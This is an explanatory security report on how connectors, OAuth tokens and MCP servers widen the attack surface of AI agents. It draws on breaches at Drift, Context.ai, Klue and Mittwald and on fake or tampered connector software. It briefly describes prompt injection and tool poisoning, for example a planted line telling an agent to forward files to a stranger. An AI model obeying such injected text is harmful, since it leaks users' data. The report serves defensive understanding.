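# Third-Party Connectors and Integrators as an Attack Surface for AI Agents

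## What connectors are and how an agent gets its access

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling software tools, with access that a person or company has given it. A tool is one action the agent can call, such as "search mail" or "delete file". Without tools, the model can only produce text. A connector is software that links an agent to an outside service and offers it a set of tools. The agent needs a connector to look up a firm's customer records, for example, or to send a message from an employee's account. Some vendors call their connectors "plugins" or "apps".

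The company that uses the agent often wrote none of this software. One firm supplies the model, other firms write and run the connectors, and an integrator (an outside firm or person that builds, connects, tests or maintains an AI deployment) may put it all together. A system's "attack surface" is all the places where an attacker could try to get in. Connectors and integrators enlarge it because each can reach the company's data or influence what the agent does with it.

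### The Model Context Protocol

Developers used to write a separate connector for each pairing of AI application and service, so M applications and N services could require M × N connectors. If everyone builds to a shared standard, each application and each service needs only one implementation, or M + N in all. For ten applications and a hundred services, that means 110 implementations instead of 1,000 connectors. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025), a survey of security research on the subject, also describes a stage in between, when OpenAI and others had plugin formats that tied developers to one vendor.

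The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has become the common open standard by which agents discover and call tools. The AI company Anthropic released it in November 2024 to avoid the need for a custom build for every new data source, according to its *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024). The Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, has overseen the standard since December 2025. An MCP server is a connector built to this standard. Despite the name, it is just a program and may well run on someone's laptop.

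In Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview*, the AI application opens one "client" for each MCP server it uses. The client requests the server's list of tools, and the server returns each tool's name, a plain-language description of what it does and when to use it, and a specification of its inputs. The application then merges the lists from all its servers into a single list that the model reads. The model therefore chooses its actions partly based on descriptions that each connector's author wrote.

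Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), published on July 28, reported more than 400 million monthly downloads of the MCP software development kits (SDKs, the ready-made code developers use to build MCP software) and more than 950 servers in the directory for Claude, Anthropic's model. On the same day, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) put monthly downloads at close to half a billion. Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), in *Two Years of MCP Builders*, later counted more than 700 million downloads in the 30 days to November 23, up from somewhat over 90 million in November 2025. Downloads are a poor measure of the number of users because automated build systems fetch the same package repeatedly, so the trend is more informative than the level. Usage also seems to have grown sharply. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless*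 (2026) reported that MCP tool calls from ChatGPT users reached 98 times their January level by August, but gave no absolute number.

Counts of connectors vary widely by source. *Anthropic's MCP Passes 700 Million Monthly Downloads* (Faisal, 2026) reports more than 10,000 for Claude alone in November, which is so far above July's 950 that it probably covers more than the directory. Mistral's *Bringing more control over your connectors* says the French AI company offers over 60 ready-made connectors and lets customers add their own MCP servers. *MCP servers ranked by measured installs*, from the small tracking site AgentMarketIndex, gives the highest count, with 78,140 listings on December 5, 2026, nearly all in the official MCP registry. The site could measure installs for 24,806 of them, and ten listings accounted for about 65% of those installs. These figures are rough because they leave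 out connectors with no downloadable package, but they suggest that a fault in one popular connector would reach far more companies than a fault in a thousand obscure ones.

### One request from end to end

Suppose an employee types "find the contract and email it to the client" into an agent application. The firm's document service runs its own connector, and a separate company runs the connector to the firm's mail provider.

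The application sends the employee's words to the model, along with descriptions of the available tools. The model responds with a tool call to search the documents for a contract with this client. In the design that Gaire and colleagues describe, every call from the model to a data source goes through the application, which can ask the user to approve the call before passing it on. The application's client then sends the call to the document connector with a token, a string that proves a permission. The connector checks the token, runs the search and returns the contract, and the application adds the text to the model's input.

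Next the model calls the mail connector's "send message" tool, giving a recipient and an attachment. The connector company doesn't own the mailbox, so it also needs the mail provider's permission. Model Context Protocol's *Security best practices* forbids the connector company from forwarding the token it got from the application, partly because the mail provider's records might then no longer show who was really calling. Instead, the company has to present its own token, which the mail provider issued to it when the employee first connected the account. The rule is sound, but it means that the connector company holds tokens for the mailboxes of all its customers.

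| Part | Who runs it | Credential it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | The firm | Password or other sign-in |
| Model | AI vendor | None; the application attaches the tokens |
| Agent application | AI vendor | A token for each connector |
| Document connector | Document service | The service's own internal access to the files |
| Mail connector | Connector company | A token for the employee's mailbox |
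| Mail service | Mail provider | None for the other parts; it checks the connector company's token |

A single request can involve more than two connectors. The Agentic AI Foundation gives the example of a user who asks ChatGPT to help prepare for a meeting, which may trigger calls to a calendar, Slack, email and Google Drive.

### Local connectors, remote connectors and skills

Both connectors in the example are remote, meaning that their code runs on the vendor's servers and the agent application reaches it over the internet. A local connector is a program the user downloads and runs on their own machine. The Model Context Protocol documentation gives one example of each: a local connector to the computer's file system, and Sentry's remote connector, which runs on Sentry's own platform.

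The harm a bad connector could do depends on whether it is local or remote. A local connector runs with the same privileges as the application that launched it, so unless someone has confined it, it can read the same files and run the same commands. But the customer has a copy of the code and can inspect it and keep it from changing. A remote connector can't access the user's disk, but the customer never sees its code and the vendor can change it at any time. It also typically serves many customers, so one break-in can expose them all. Gaire and colleagues pass on a warning that people who use "MCP server" loosely for both kinds misjudge what each can access. Some companies avoid choosing between local and vendor-run connectors by running their own remote connectors inside a private network, and Anthropic has been testing a way for Claude to reach these without exposing them to the public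 internet.

Connectors have also begun to carry skills. A skill is a package of written instructions, often with scripts, that extends an agent. For example, a tool might let an agent change a product listing, while a skill tells it how to redesign the whole shop. Until recently, users installed skills separately. Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026) describes a feature that lets an MCP server publish skills alongside its tools. Claude loads a skill when a task calls for it, and the skill updates whenever the server does. The feature is in public beta. It is on by default for individual paid plans, but an administrator has to enable it on Team plans. Users no longer have to install these skills themselves, but they have to trust the connector's vendor with more, because the vendor now supplies the agent with instructions as well as actions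 and can revise those instructions without asking anyone.

### How OAuth grants access

Connectors usually get access to an account through OAuth, a 2007 standard that lets one application act in another without the user handing over a password. This permission is called an OAuth grant, and either a user or an administrator can give it. The grant's scope is the set of named permissions it covers, such as "read mail".

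For remote connectors, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) fixes the sequence, leaving aside some checks:

1. The application calls the connector without a token. The connector refuses, and points to the authorization server, the system that issues tokens for it. It should also name the scopes that the call needs.
2. The application opens the user's browser at the authorization server. The user signs in there and sees a consent screen, which asks whether this application may have these permissions.
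3. If the user agrees, the authorization server sends a short code back through the browser. The application exchanges the code for an access token, and often for a refresh token too.
4. The application repeats its call, and attaches the access token to this and every later request.

An access token is short-lived. When it expires, the application uses a refresh token to get a new one without involving the user. Ordinary web applications have worked this way for years, but agents depend on it more. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) points out that refresh tokens let an agent keep working across several systems long after the user last did anything.

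Anyone who holds either string can use it. The Model Context Protocol requires a connector to check that a token was issued for it, so a token for one service can't be used at another. The check doesn't show whether the caller is the rightful application or someone with a stolen copy.

The consent screen is also a weaker safeguard than it looks. The employee in the example wanted to send one contract, but a scope such as "read mail" covers the whole mailbox and remains in force after the contract is sent. If a connector doesn't name the scopes it needs, the rules say the application should request every scope on the connector's published list, which is supposed to be minimal. Some employees never see a consent screen, because with the enterprise feature that Anthropic describes, an administrator authorises a connector once and staff find it connected when they first log in. MCP also makes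 authorisation optional. Under its rules, connectors that communicate directly with the application on the same machine should skip the OAuth sequence and take their credentials from the machine's settings. In practice, that often means using a long-lived key that somebody pasted into a file.

Someone who suspects a break-in will usually change their password, but this may not end access through a connector. The authorization server asks for the password only when the user signs in, at step 2. After that, the connector checks only the token, which doesn't contain the password or depend on it. Some services cancel grants when a user changes their password, but OAuth doesn't require this. The reliable remedy is to revoke the grant, which tells the authorization server to stop honouring it. Even then, an access token already issued may work until it expires, because many services check tokens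 without contacting the issuer again.

It's also easy to revoke the wrong grant. Entori's *Before You Allow*, a guide for ordinary users, tells readers to find both the disconnect button in the assistant and the separate account grant in the source service. In the contract example, disconnecting the mail connector from the agent cuts the link between the application and the connector company. The connector company may still hold a working token for the mailbox until the employee removes it in the mail account's own settings.

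### Four kinds of access path

An access path is any way for someone other than the intended user to reach data the agent can access or to steer what the agent does. The contract example contains four kinds.

The connector company keeps mailbox tokens for all its customers. An attacker who breaks in and copies them can call the mail provider directly. The attack doesn't involve the model, so it works even when every agent is switched off.

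A connector's code can be hostile, either because its author wrote it that way or because an attacker tampered with it. Even when the model picks the right tool and recipient, a hostile connector can send the contract to the client as asked and send a second copy somewhere else. A local connector could also go through the user's files. Here too, the attack works without fooling the model, which can't see what the code does after the call.

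The connector's text can mislead the agent, and this kind of attack works only if the model is fooled. Prompt injection is text that the agent reads and follows as if it were an instruction from its user. It is usually called tool poisoning when the text is in a tool's description. Researchers call it indirect prompt injection when the text is in a document, an email or other data that a tool returns. The contract itself could contain a line telling the agent to forward the rest of the folder to a stranger. The attacker may have done nothing more than get a document into a shared folder, even if the connector's code is clean and only authorized parties hold the tokens.

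Finally, people outside the organization can have access. An integrator's staff may hold administrator accounts, test logins or copies of keys, and may keep them after the job ends. A staff member could misuse that access, or an attacker could take over an honest staff member's account. Neither requires fooling the model, although someone with this much access could also rewrite the agent's instructions.

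Only one of the four paths depends on a mistake by the model. Much of the research on agent security goes into making models harder to trick. That work helps against misleading text, but stolen tokens, hostile code and outsiders' accounts would remain threats even if a model never fell for an injection. Attackers can also combine the paths. Someone who steals a connector developer's login can publish a hostile update under a trusted name and use the same update to rewrite the descriptions that the model reads.

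## When the company behind a connector is breached

Delegated access is permission for a vendor to act in a customer's accounts on other services. For example, a company that connects a sales chatbot to its Salesforce customer records gives the chatbot's vendor delegated access to them. The vendor stores a token for every customer, like the mail connector company in the contract example.

If 500 companies have connected the same vendor, an attacker who breaks into the vendor can copy all 500 access tokens instead of breaking into each company separately to reach its records. The companies' own defences barely matter at that point, because a stolen token usually works without any login.

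In 2025 and 2026 attackers did this to at least three vendors of AI products.

### Salesloft Drift

Drift, which Salesloft bought in 2024, makes an AI chatbot that companies usually connect to Salesforce, where they keep track of their dealings with customers. The Record's *Salesloft* gives the preliminary findings of Mandiant, the incident response firm that investigated the attack. It began in March 2025 with a Salesloft account on GitHub, where many software companies keep their code. The intruder had access to the account until June and used it to download code, add a guest user and set up automated workflows. The intruder also spent months exploring Salesloft's and Drift's systems, and got into Drift's cloud environment on Amazon Web Services (AWS), which held the customers' tokens. The article doesn't make clear how the intruder got from the code to the cloud environment, though developers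 sometimes leave cloud keys in their code.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's account of the campaign, dates the theft of customer data from August 8 to at least August 18. The attacker counted the records in customers' Salesforce accounts and exported large volumes of them. Many were support tickets, which can contain credentials that people have pasted in. The attacker searched the stolen data for AWS access keys, passwords and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Larsen and colleagues judged that collecting such credentials was the main aim. An attacker who stole a company's customer list through Drift could therefore also find credentials for a database that the company had never connected to Drift.

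Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the Drift application's tokens on August 20, 12 days after the theft began. At the time, Salesloft wrongly believed that customers who hadn't connected Salesforce were safe. On August 28, Google's investigators confirmed that the attacker had also stolen tokens for a separate product, Drift Email, and used them on August 9 to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google then revoked those tokens, roughly 19 days after the attacker used them. The delay came from incomplete knowledge of which tokens the vendor had lost.

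Austin Larsen, the lead author of Google's account, told The Record that there were at least 700 victims. They included the security companies Cloudflare, Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks, so customer carelessness was probably not the main problem.

### Context.ai and Vercel

The next case involved a product much closer to a full AI agent. In June 2025 Context.ai released an office suite in which agents build presentations, documents and spreadsheets. One feature let the agents act in a user's other applications through another company's service. Vercel, a cloud platform that hosts websites and applications, was not a Context.ai customer, but at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, as Context.ai later acknowledged in its *Security Incident Response Statement* (2026).

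That statement and the security bulletin from Vercel (2026) together give the following sequence:

1. In March 2026 an attacker got into Context.ai's AWS environment. Context.ai detected the intrusion, hired the security firm CrowdStrike, told one customer it had identified as affected, and closed the environment down.
2. Before the shutdown, the attacker had "likely" taken OAuth tokens belonging to some users of the office suite.
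3. The attacker apparently used one of these tokens to enter Vercel's Google Workspace, took over the employee's account there, and from it reached the employee's Vercel account.
4. From that account the attacker moved into Vercel's internal systems and decrypted some customers' environment variables. These are settings that a hosted program reads when it runs, and they often include passwords and keys. The attacker got the ones that customers had not marked as "sensitive".

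Context.ai learned only in April, after Vercel supplied information, that someone had also copied an unknown number of its users' tokens. For some weeks before that, the vendor thought it had dealt with the incident. Closing the servers was sensible, but it didn't cancel the copied tokens, which Google still had to revoke.

Neither company explains how the attacker got into Context.ai, so the available explanation comes from outside researchers. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026), citing the security company Hudson Rock and the news site CyberScoop, reports that Lumma, an infostealer, infected a Context.ai employee's computer in about February 2026. Infostealers are malware that quietly copies saved passwords, login cookies and other credentials. The employee had reportedly downloaded cheats for the game Roblox. This account is plausible but has weaker support than the rest of the attack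 chain. Trend Micro marks the infection as confirmed and lists Context.ai's bulletin among the sources, but the bulletin doesn't mention an infostealer. Trend Micro also had to correct its first version, which dated the initial compromise to June 2024 and had the attacker inside for 22 months instead of about two.

The two companies also emphasize different failures when explaining who was responsible. Vercel traces the incident to the compromise of Context.ai, while Context.ai points out that Vercel's own Google settings seem to have let an employee grant such broad permissions over a company account. Both points seem right. Because an individual employee granted the permissions, a review of Vercel's official vendors could easily have missed Context.ai.

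Vercel's customers were the least able to prevent the breach. To them Context.ai was in effect a fourth party, a supplier of their supplier, and most had probably never heard of it. Vercel initially found a limited subset of customers whose variables the attacker had exposed, then found a small number more in a broader search of its logs. It closed the incident on October 16. One customer said publicly that on April 10, nine days before Vercel disclosed the breach, OpenAI had sent a warning about a leaked key that existed only in Vercel. Trend Micro rightly treats this as a single unconfirmed report. If it is accurate, someone had already exposed at least one stolen key before customers knew they needed to replace theirs.

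Vercel, the one organisation whose losses became public, also warned that the breach of Context.ai's application could affect its hundreds of users at many organisations.

### Klue

Klue sells an AI platform for tracking competitors. Its "Battlecards" product gives salespeople short reference documents inside Salesforce. Klue published its *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026) after CrowdStrike finished examining Klue's systems on June 30.

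On June 11, 2026, an attacker used a GitHub personal access token, a key that lets software act as a GitHub user, to insert code into the service that runs Klue's connections to other platforms. The code collected customers' credentials for those platforms, including access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. The service has to handle these tokens to do its job, so hostile code inside it can collect them without breaking into a separate store. On June 12, Salesforce told Klue about suspicious activity from the service. The same morning, Klue shut down the affected servers, disabled the GitHub tokens and replaced the OAuth credentials.

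CrowdStrike couldn't establish how the attacker had obtained the GitHub token. Hackread's *Salesforce Disables Klue Integration After OAuth Token Theft Hits Customer Data* (2026) reports a finding by Huntress, a security firm that was itself a victim, that the attacker got in through an old testing credential that was no longer used but still worked. *Cybersecurity Alert* (2026), from FINRA, the body that oversees American brokerage firms, credits Klue with detecting the breach, but Klue credits Salesforce. Klue's account is easier to believe because it is less flattering to Klue.

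Revoking the tokens within about a day was very fast by the standards of the Drift case, but still too slow for several customers. ThaiCERT's *Salesforce Disables Klue Integration After OAuth Token Theft Affects Some Customer Data* (2026) describes nearly 1,000 data requests within 15 minutes, and more than six hours of continuous theft in some networks. The victims it names include Huntress, the device-management company Jamf and the intelligence firm Recorded Future. They lost mostly commercial information, such as contact lists, quotes and sales emails. *Klue Security Incident*, from Gong, whose sales software also connected to Klue, gives user names, job titles and email addresses as examples of what the attacker saw. The total number of victims is uncertain, but eSecurity Planet's *Klue Breach Exposes Salesforce Data at Cybersecurity Firms* counted at least nine organisations. FINRA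 described a continuing extortion campaign by a group calling itself Icarus.

The security vendor Nudge Security also points out that a company could be at risk even if it never used Klue. A supplier's Salesforce account contains its clients' names, addresses and correspondence, so anyone who obtains the supplier's records also obtains those clients' details.

### Tokens taken from other places

An attacker can get in through a service's own connector as well as through a vendor that sits between the customer and the service. This happened at Mittwald, a German web host that ran an MCP server so customers' AI assistants could manage their hosting accounts. *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026) retells the timeline that Mittwald's managing director, Robert Meyer, published on November 7, 2026. The attacker first tested a flaw in the MCP server on October 21,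 then spent several days registering test accounts and behaving much like an ordinary customer. On October 27 the attacker opened another account and exploited the flaw five minutes later. Mittwald noticed on November 4 and switched the server off.

The attacker used the flaw to read session tokens, which a service issues after login to keep the user logged in. Mittwald found that the attacker had taken no passwords, but each token gave access to every project its owner could manage, and the company counted 56 compromised projects. Only customers who had used the MCP server were affected. Mittwald revoked all the tokens and told anyone who had used the server since October 27 to assume a compromise and replace any credentials for other services stored in their projects. Drift's and Vercel's customers faced the same second round of exposure through stored credentials.

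Alexander Martin (2026) notes in *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host* that it was unclear whether the flaw lay in Mittwald's own code or in the open-source MCP libraries. A flaw in a shared library could be present in many other connectors. On November 13, Cornelißen (2026) reported in *Mittwald* that the MCP server was still offline, and Mittwald had not yet given the cause. A second attack, on the night before November 12, had come through the company's website, and Mittwald found no sign that it reached internal systems.

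Companies that build their own assistants can lose tokens too. In *We don't need to hack your AI Agent to hack your AI*, Rehme, Piontek and Marx, who work on security testing at the consultancy SRLabs, describe testing an assistant that a large enterprise had put on the public internet. The enterprise had left a debugging feature switched on, so a malformed request returned an error page containing the administrator's username and password. The researchers could use these to read every conversation, open uploaded files and change the agent's settings. The administration panel also displayed users' Microsoft sign-in tokens in plain text. The tokens were still valid, and one gave access to a directory with millions of employee profiles. The enterprise has since fixed the faults.

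The simplest target is the user's own computer. In late August 2026, Anthropic emailed some Claude users to tell them that infostealer malware had copied their login sessions. *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions* (Zorz, 2026) explains that the malware takes the session cookie, a small file that keeps a browser signed in. The site treats anyone who presents the cookie as a user who has already passed the password and two-factor checks. Anthropic cancelled the stolen sessions by signing the affected users out, then removed their saved payment cards and refunded unauthorised charges. It had no reason to think the malware was connected to Claude.

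The thieves seem to have wanted free computing. The longer version of the email in Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Warns Hackers Are Stealing Claude Sessions To Hijack Accounts* describes them using up the victims' paid allowance. An agent account can be worth more than its allowance because an intruder could in principle ask Claude to search the owner's mail through a connector, but neither report of the incident mentions anyone doing so.

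### Working out the blast radius

The blast radius of a breach is everything the attacker can reach after one compromise. A rough way to put a number on it is to multiply three things:

customers × systems per grant × days until revocation

The result is in system-days, where one system-day is one system open to the attacker for one day. "Systems per grant" is best read loosely, as the number of systems the vendor's tokens open for each customer, because grants vary in scope. A single Google grant may cover mail, files and a calendar, while a vendor like Klue needs a separate grant for each platform.

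| Case | Customers | Systems | Days | System-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift, Salesforce only | 700 | 1 | 12 | 8,400 |
| Klue, worst case | 500 | 9 | 1 | 4,500 |
| Klue, reported victims | 9 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Mittwald | 56 projects | 1 | 8 | 448 |

The worst case for Klue assumes that all 500 customers reported by Henry Martin (2026) for the trade site Salesforce Ben had connected all nine platforms on FINRA's list, which includes Salesforce, HubSpot, Google Drive and Slack. That gives 4,500 systems, though few customers can have connected all nine platforms. The gap between 4,500 and 9 is mostly the difference between what the attacker might have reached and what victims have admitted to losing, and the true figure is somewhere in between. If Klue had taken as long as Salesloft to revoke the tokens, its worst case would have been 54,000 system-days, more than six times the figure for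 Drift.

Context.ai isn't in the table because the companies haven't published the numbers. If we guess that 300 people had each granted access to mail, files and a calendar, and that their tokens had stayed valid for 30 days, the total would be 27,000 system-days. On those assumptions, a small company with a little-known product could have a larger blast radius than Drift had through Salesforce.

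The formula treats every day as equally damaging, but the first day is usually much the worst. At the rate ThaiCERT describes, an attacker can copy a great deal within hours, so cutting revocation from twelve days to one may prevent much less than eleven-twelfths of the damage. Attackers may also be getting faster. Vercel's chief executive and Mittwald's managing director both suspected that AI had helped the intruders, judging mainly by how fast they worked. This is weak evidence, because ordinary scripts are also fast, but a fast attacker leaves less time for a useful response whether or not AI is involved.

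The other fault is that the count includes only the first set of systems. Suppose one in ten of Drift's 700 known victims had one working cloud key in a support ticket. The attacker would have gained 70 keys that still worked after Drift's tokens were revoked. The number of credentials per victim could be much higher for a hosting company. Trend Micro estimates that a typical Vercel project has 10 to 30 environment variables, so a company with 50 projects might have 500 to 1,500. Not all are secrets, but somebody has to check each one and replace those that are.

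### Is this just ordinary software risk?

No model did anything wrong in any of these cases, which is an obvious objection to including them in a discussion of AI agents. The attackers stole credentials and used them. A plain reporting tool with the same access to Salesforce would have lost the same records as Drift's chatbot. Security people saw a familiar pattern. Henry Martin compares the Klue breach to the earlier compromises of Drift and Gainsight, and Nudge Security also likens it to Drift. Rehme and colleagues write that every fault in their own case was well known and that the "poor agent was certainly not at fault".

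The objection is correct about how the attacks worked. That is somewhat encouraging, because companies already know how to revoke tokens and retire old credentials, and they don't have to wait for better models to do either.

The usual reply is that agents make the problem bigger. A reporting tool needs to read one database, but an agent may need several systems for a single request, and it needs permission to change data as well as read it if it is to act on what it finds. Users can't easily predict what they will ask for next, so they are tempted to approve everything. On this view, the number of customers and the number of days in the formula stay roughly the same, while the middle term, the access each customer grants, increases. Rehme and colleagues similarly argue that AI applications "accumulate powerful credentials by design".

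The Context.ai case is the best evidence for this. The product's agents were meant to act across a user's applications, and a Vercel employee granted it "Allow All". That grant opened a path from a presentation-building tool to the hosting company's internal systems. The evidence is limited, though, because ordinary applications can also request broad permissions, and stricter settings at Vercel might have blocked the grant. It also isn't publicly known which permissions "Allow All" included, or whether the product could have worked with fewer.

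The other cases support the reply less than one might expect. Klue's nine platforms show how many systems one vendor can end up having access to, but its product is a research tool for sales teams, and such tools connected many platforms before they were called AI. Drift had by far the most known victims, but the breach was so large because of the number of customers, and nearly all the reported damage came through a single system, Salesforce. The SRLabs case is weaker support than the researchers' general claim implies. The tokens that opened the directory of millions apparently came from the assistant's sign-in feature, and many websites that let people log in with a Microsoft account have something similar. As far as anyone has reported, the Claude thefts didn't involve connectors.

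The Mittwald case supports a slightly different and perhaps better argument. The stolen tokens gave the attacker only a customer's normal rights, but the attacker had a way in only because customers wanted to connect AI assistants to their hosting accounts. Demand for agents leads companies to build connectors to systems that previously had none, and each new connector is another place where tokens can leak, even if every agent asks for the narrowest permissions possible.

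These cases are not enough to test the argument about wider scopes, because none of them offers a comparison between agent products and ordinary ones. Testing it would require a survey of the permissions each kind of product requests and how many systems customers connect to each. It is reasonable to expect agents to hold broader access because of the work people want them to do, but only one incident so far is a good example, and several others would have looked much the same without any AI.

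## Malicious and tampered connector software

An attacker can get a company's tokens without breaking into the vendor that stores them if someone at the company runs the attacker's code. Hostile connector code is code that runs as part of a connector, or the software around it, and works against the person who installed it.

An attack through connector software usually takes one of four forms:

- The connector is a fake. The attacker writes it, or copies a real one, and publishes it under a plausible name.
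- The connector is genuine, but an attacker has taken over its publisher's account and releases a bad version under the publisher's name.
- The connector and its publisher are both sound, but the connector depends on a library that an attacker has poisoned.
- The program on the user's side is honest but has a flaw, and a hostile server exploits it.

Checking who published a connector should catch many fakes. It won't catch malicious code released through a stolen publisher account, because the publisher's name is correct, and it rarely covers the dozens of libraries the connector depends on.

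### Fake connectors on GitHub

In November 2026 the security firm Apiiro reported two fake MCP servers on GitHub that posed as tools for checking a trader's volume and reward points on the cryptocurrency exchanges Lighter and Aster (The Hacker News, *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users*, 2026). The user had to download one and add it to the settings of an agent such as Claude, Cursor or Cline. As soon as the agent started the server, a hidden task began fetching malware. In Apiiro's test on a Windows machine, the malware arrived about 18 seconds after the first launch.

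One part of the malware stole data from browsers, cryptocurrency wallets and other applications. Another part monitored the clipboard and replaced any wallet address the user copied with one of 23 addresses built into the malware. Those addresses had received about $49,900, with the first payments in February. This is a poor estimate of what the fake connectors earned, because the operation also offered trading bots, wallet tools and other software. ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026) reports that only two of the operation's 36 repositories (GitHub's name for project folders) online at the time were MCP servers. Apiiro gave no number of victims.

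The attackers also manipulated GitHub's search results. Apiiro ran 54 searches that a developer might try, and one of the operation's repositories ranked first in 18 of them. Of the 1,319 accounts that had starred, copied or posted on the repositories Apiiro measured, 1,222 appeared to have been created in batches. A bot had written more than 99% of the recorded changes, which made the projects look active. All this would have reassured someone who judged a connector by its popularity and recent activity. GitHub had removed 17 of the repositories by November 26, but the operation was still adding new ones two days later.

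Other attackers have copied real connectors. The security company Straiker traced a cloned MCP server for the Oura health-tracking ring to a group of fake accounts that vouched for one another. The accounts submitted the clone to genuine registries, including MCP Market, where it was listed alongside legitimate servers. Straiker recognised it as a coordinated fake because it named the fake accounts as contributors but left out the original author.

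An even simpler trick is to give a malicious package a name that people are likely to type. OSV's *MAL-2026-5479* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws and malicious packages, describes a package called "mcp-server-github". The official one has a longer name that begins with "@modelcontextprotocol". The fake sent details of the user's machine to an outside address during installation, before any agent started it.

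### Why approval prompts come too late

Many agent applications ask the user to approve each tool call. This sounds like a defence against a malicious connector, but the order of events for a local connector defeats it:

1. The application starts the connector's program.
2. The application asks the program for its list of tools.
3. The model reads the list and chooses a tool.
4. The application asks the user to approve the call.
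5. The connector carries it out.

Apiiro's fake servers did their damage at step 1. The application can't show the prompt earlier, because it doesn't know what tools exist until the program is running. By then, an unconfined program already has the user's privileges. The important decision is whether to install the connector, and people often make it by pasting a few lines from a web page.

User approval is also a weak defense at step 5. The approval prompt shows only the model's request, so it would look the same whether the mail connector works as it should or secretly sends a second copy of the contract. Approval prompts are more useful when the connector works properly but malicious text has misled the model, since the user may then notice a strange request.

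### The tampered Claude Code extension

On October 29, 2026, the marketplace of the AI code editor Cursor served a modified copy of the Claude Code extension for about 11 hours. The extension, which brings Anthropic's coding agent into the editor, is technically part of the agent rather than a connector, but developers get both in much the same way, and both run with the user's permissions.

The attacker inserted 66 lines ahead of the extension's genuine code, according to a researcher quoted in The Hacker News' *Official Claude Code Extension on Cursor Marketplace Trojanized with Persistent SSH Backdoor* (2026). The added lines ran shortly after the editor started. They added the attacker's key to the list of keys the computer accepts for remote login, tried to switch on remote login, and tried to connect to the attacker's server. They also reported the user's name and email address, along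 with the names, but not the values, of up to 40 settings that looked like credentials. People with automatic updates on could have received the malicious version without doing anything.

The damage was probably smaller than this suggests. Cursor's *Security notice* explains that switching on remote login needs administrator rights, which the extension lacked on most machines, so the attacker couldn't have logged in to those. At most 5,000 users received the bad copy.

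Early reports called this a compromise of the official extension, which would make it a case of publisher takeover. Cursor's later account, *An update on our recent security incident*, shows that the attacker took a different route:

1. Cursor had issued an access key to Fireworks, a company that trained and ran models for it. Fireworks exposed the key.
2. The attacker used the key to copy records of past coding agent sessions, mostly from 2025. A small number of them contained credentials that nobody had removed.
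3. Those credentials opened some of Cursor's business software, where the attacker found more data and more credentials.
4. The attacker used a stolen credential to place the modified extension on the cache, the store of ready copies from which Cursor's marketplace serves downloads.

The attacker had in effect taken over Cursor's marketplace. Anthropic never published the bad copy, and the public registry that supplies the marketplace never contained it. A user who checked the publisher and version number would have found nothing wrong. Comparing the file's digital fingerprint with that of the copy in the public registry would have revealed the swap, but hardly anyone does this by hand.

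### LiteLLM and Mercor

LiteLLM is an open-source library that lets a program use many AI vendors' models through one interface. Agent frameworks and MCP servers often include it, so people may have it installed without choosing it. On March 24, 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the main public registry of Python packages.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) tentatively traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran as part of its release process. An attacker had already compromised Trivy and apparently used it to steal the credentials for publishing LiteLLM. A poisoned dependency thus led to a publisher takeover, which made LiteLLM itself a poisoned dependency for everyone who built on it.

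The malicious code collected cloud credentials, database passwords, login keys and anything stored in environment variables. The second version, 1.82.8, also installed a file that Python processes each time it starts, so the code could run even when the user launched a Python program that didn't use LiteLLM.

FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) says the company was the first to report the attack to PyPI. As users tried to work out what had happened, the LiteLLM owner's account closed the public discussion as "not planned" and hundreds of bots flooded it with messages. FutureSearch concluded that the attackers very likely controlled the owner's accounts too. That would have left users without the obvious place to ask whether the package was safe.

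PyPI quarantined the packages after about 40 minutes. *Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), adds that PyPI had deleted them by 16:00 UTC, more than five hours after the first upload. LiteLLM warned everyone who had installed or upgraded the library during those five hours, not just before the quarantine.

Forty minutes is a fast response, but LiteLLM is usually downloaded millions of times a day, according to the security firm Snyk. At two million a day, there would be about 55,000 downloads in 40 minutes. Many of those would have been of an older version, because careful developers fix the exact version they use. This is why the March attack did not affect LiteLLM's official ready-to-run package.

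The best-known victim was Mercor, a $10 billion startup that recruits experts to produce training data for AI companies. Mercor told Fortune it was "one of thousands of companies" affected (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). The extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed to have taken as much as four terabytes of Mercor's data. The SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), which tracks security threats, lists 939 gigabytes of source code among the data the gang claimed to have taken.

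The breach also affected Mercor's customers, even if they had not installed the malicious package themselves, because the stolen data may have included details of how they train their models. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that Meta suspended its work with Mercor, that OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations, and that a class action affecting more than 40,000 people followed.

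How Lapsus$ got the data is less certain. SANS calls the breach a direct consequence of the LiteLLM compromise. Nolan is more cautious, noting that Mercor didn't answer questions about the gang's claims. Researchers believed that TeamPCP, the group linked to the LiteLLM attack, had begun working with Lapsus$. The obvious explanation is that TeamPCP gave Lapsus$ stolen credentials, which fits the timing, but the published evidence doesn't establish it.

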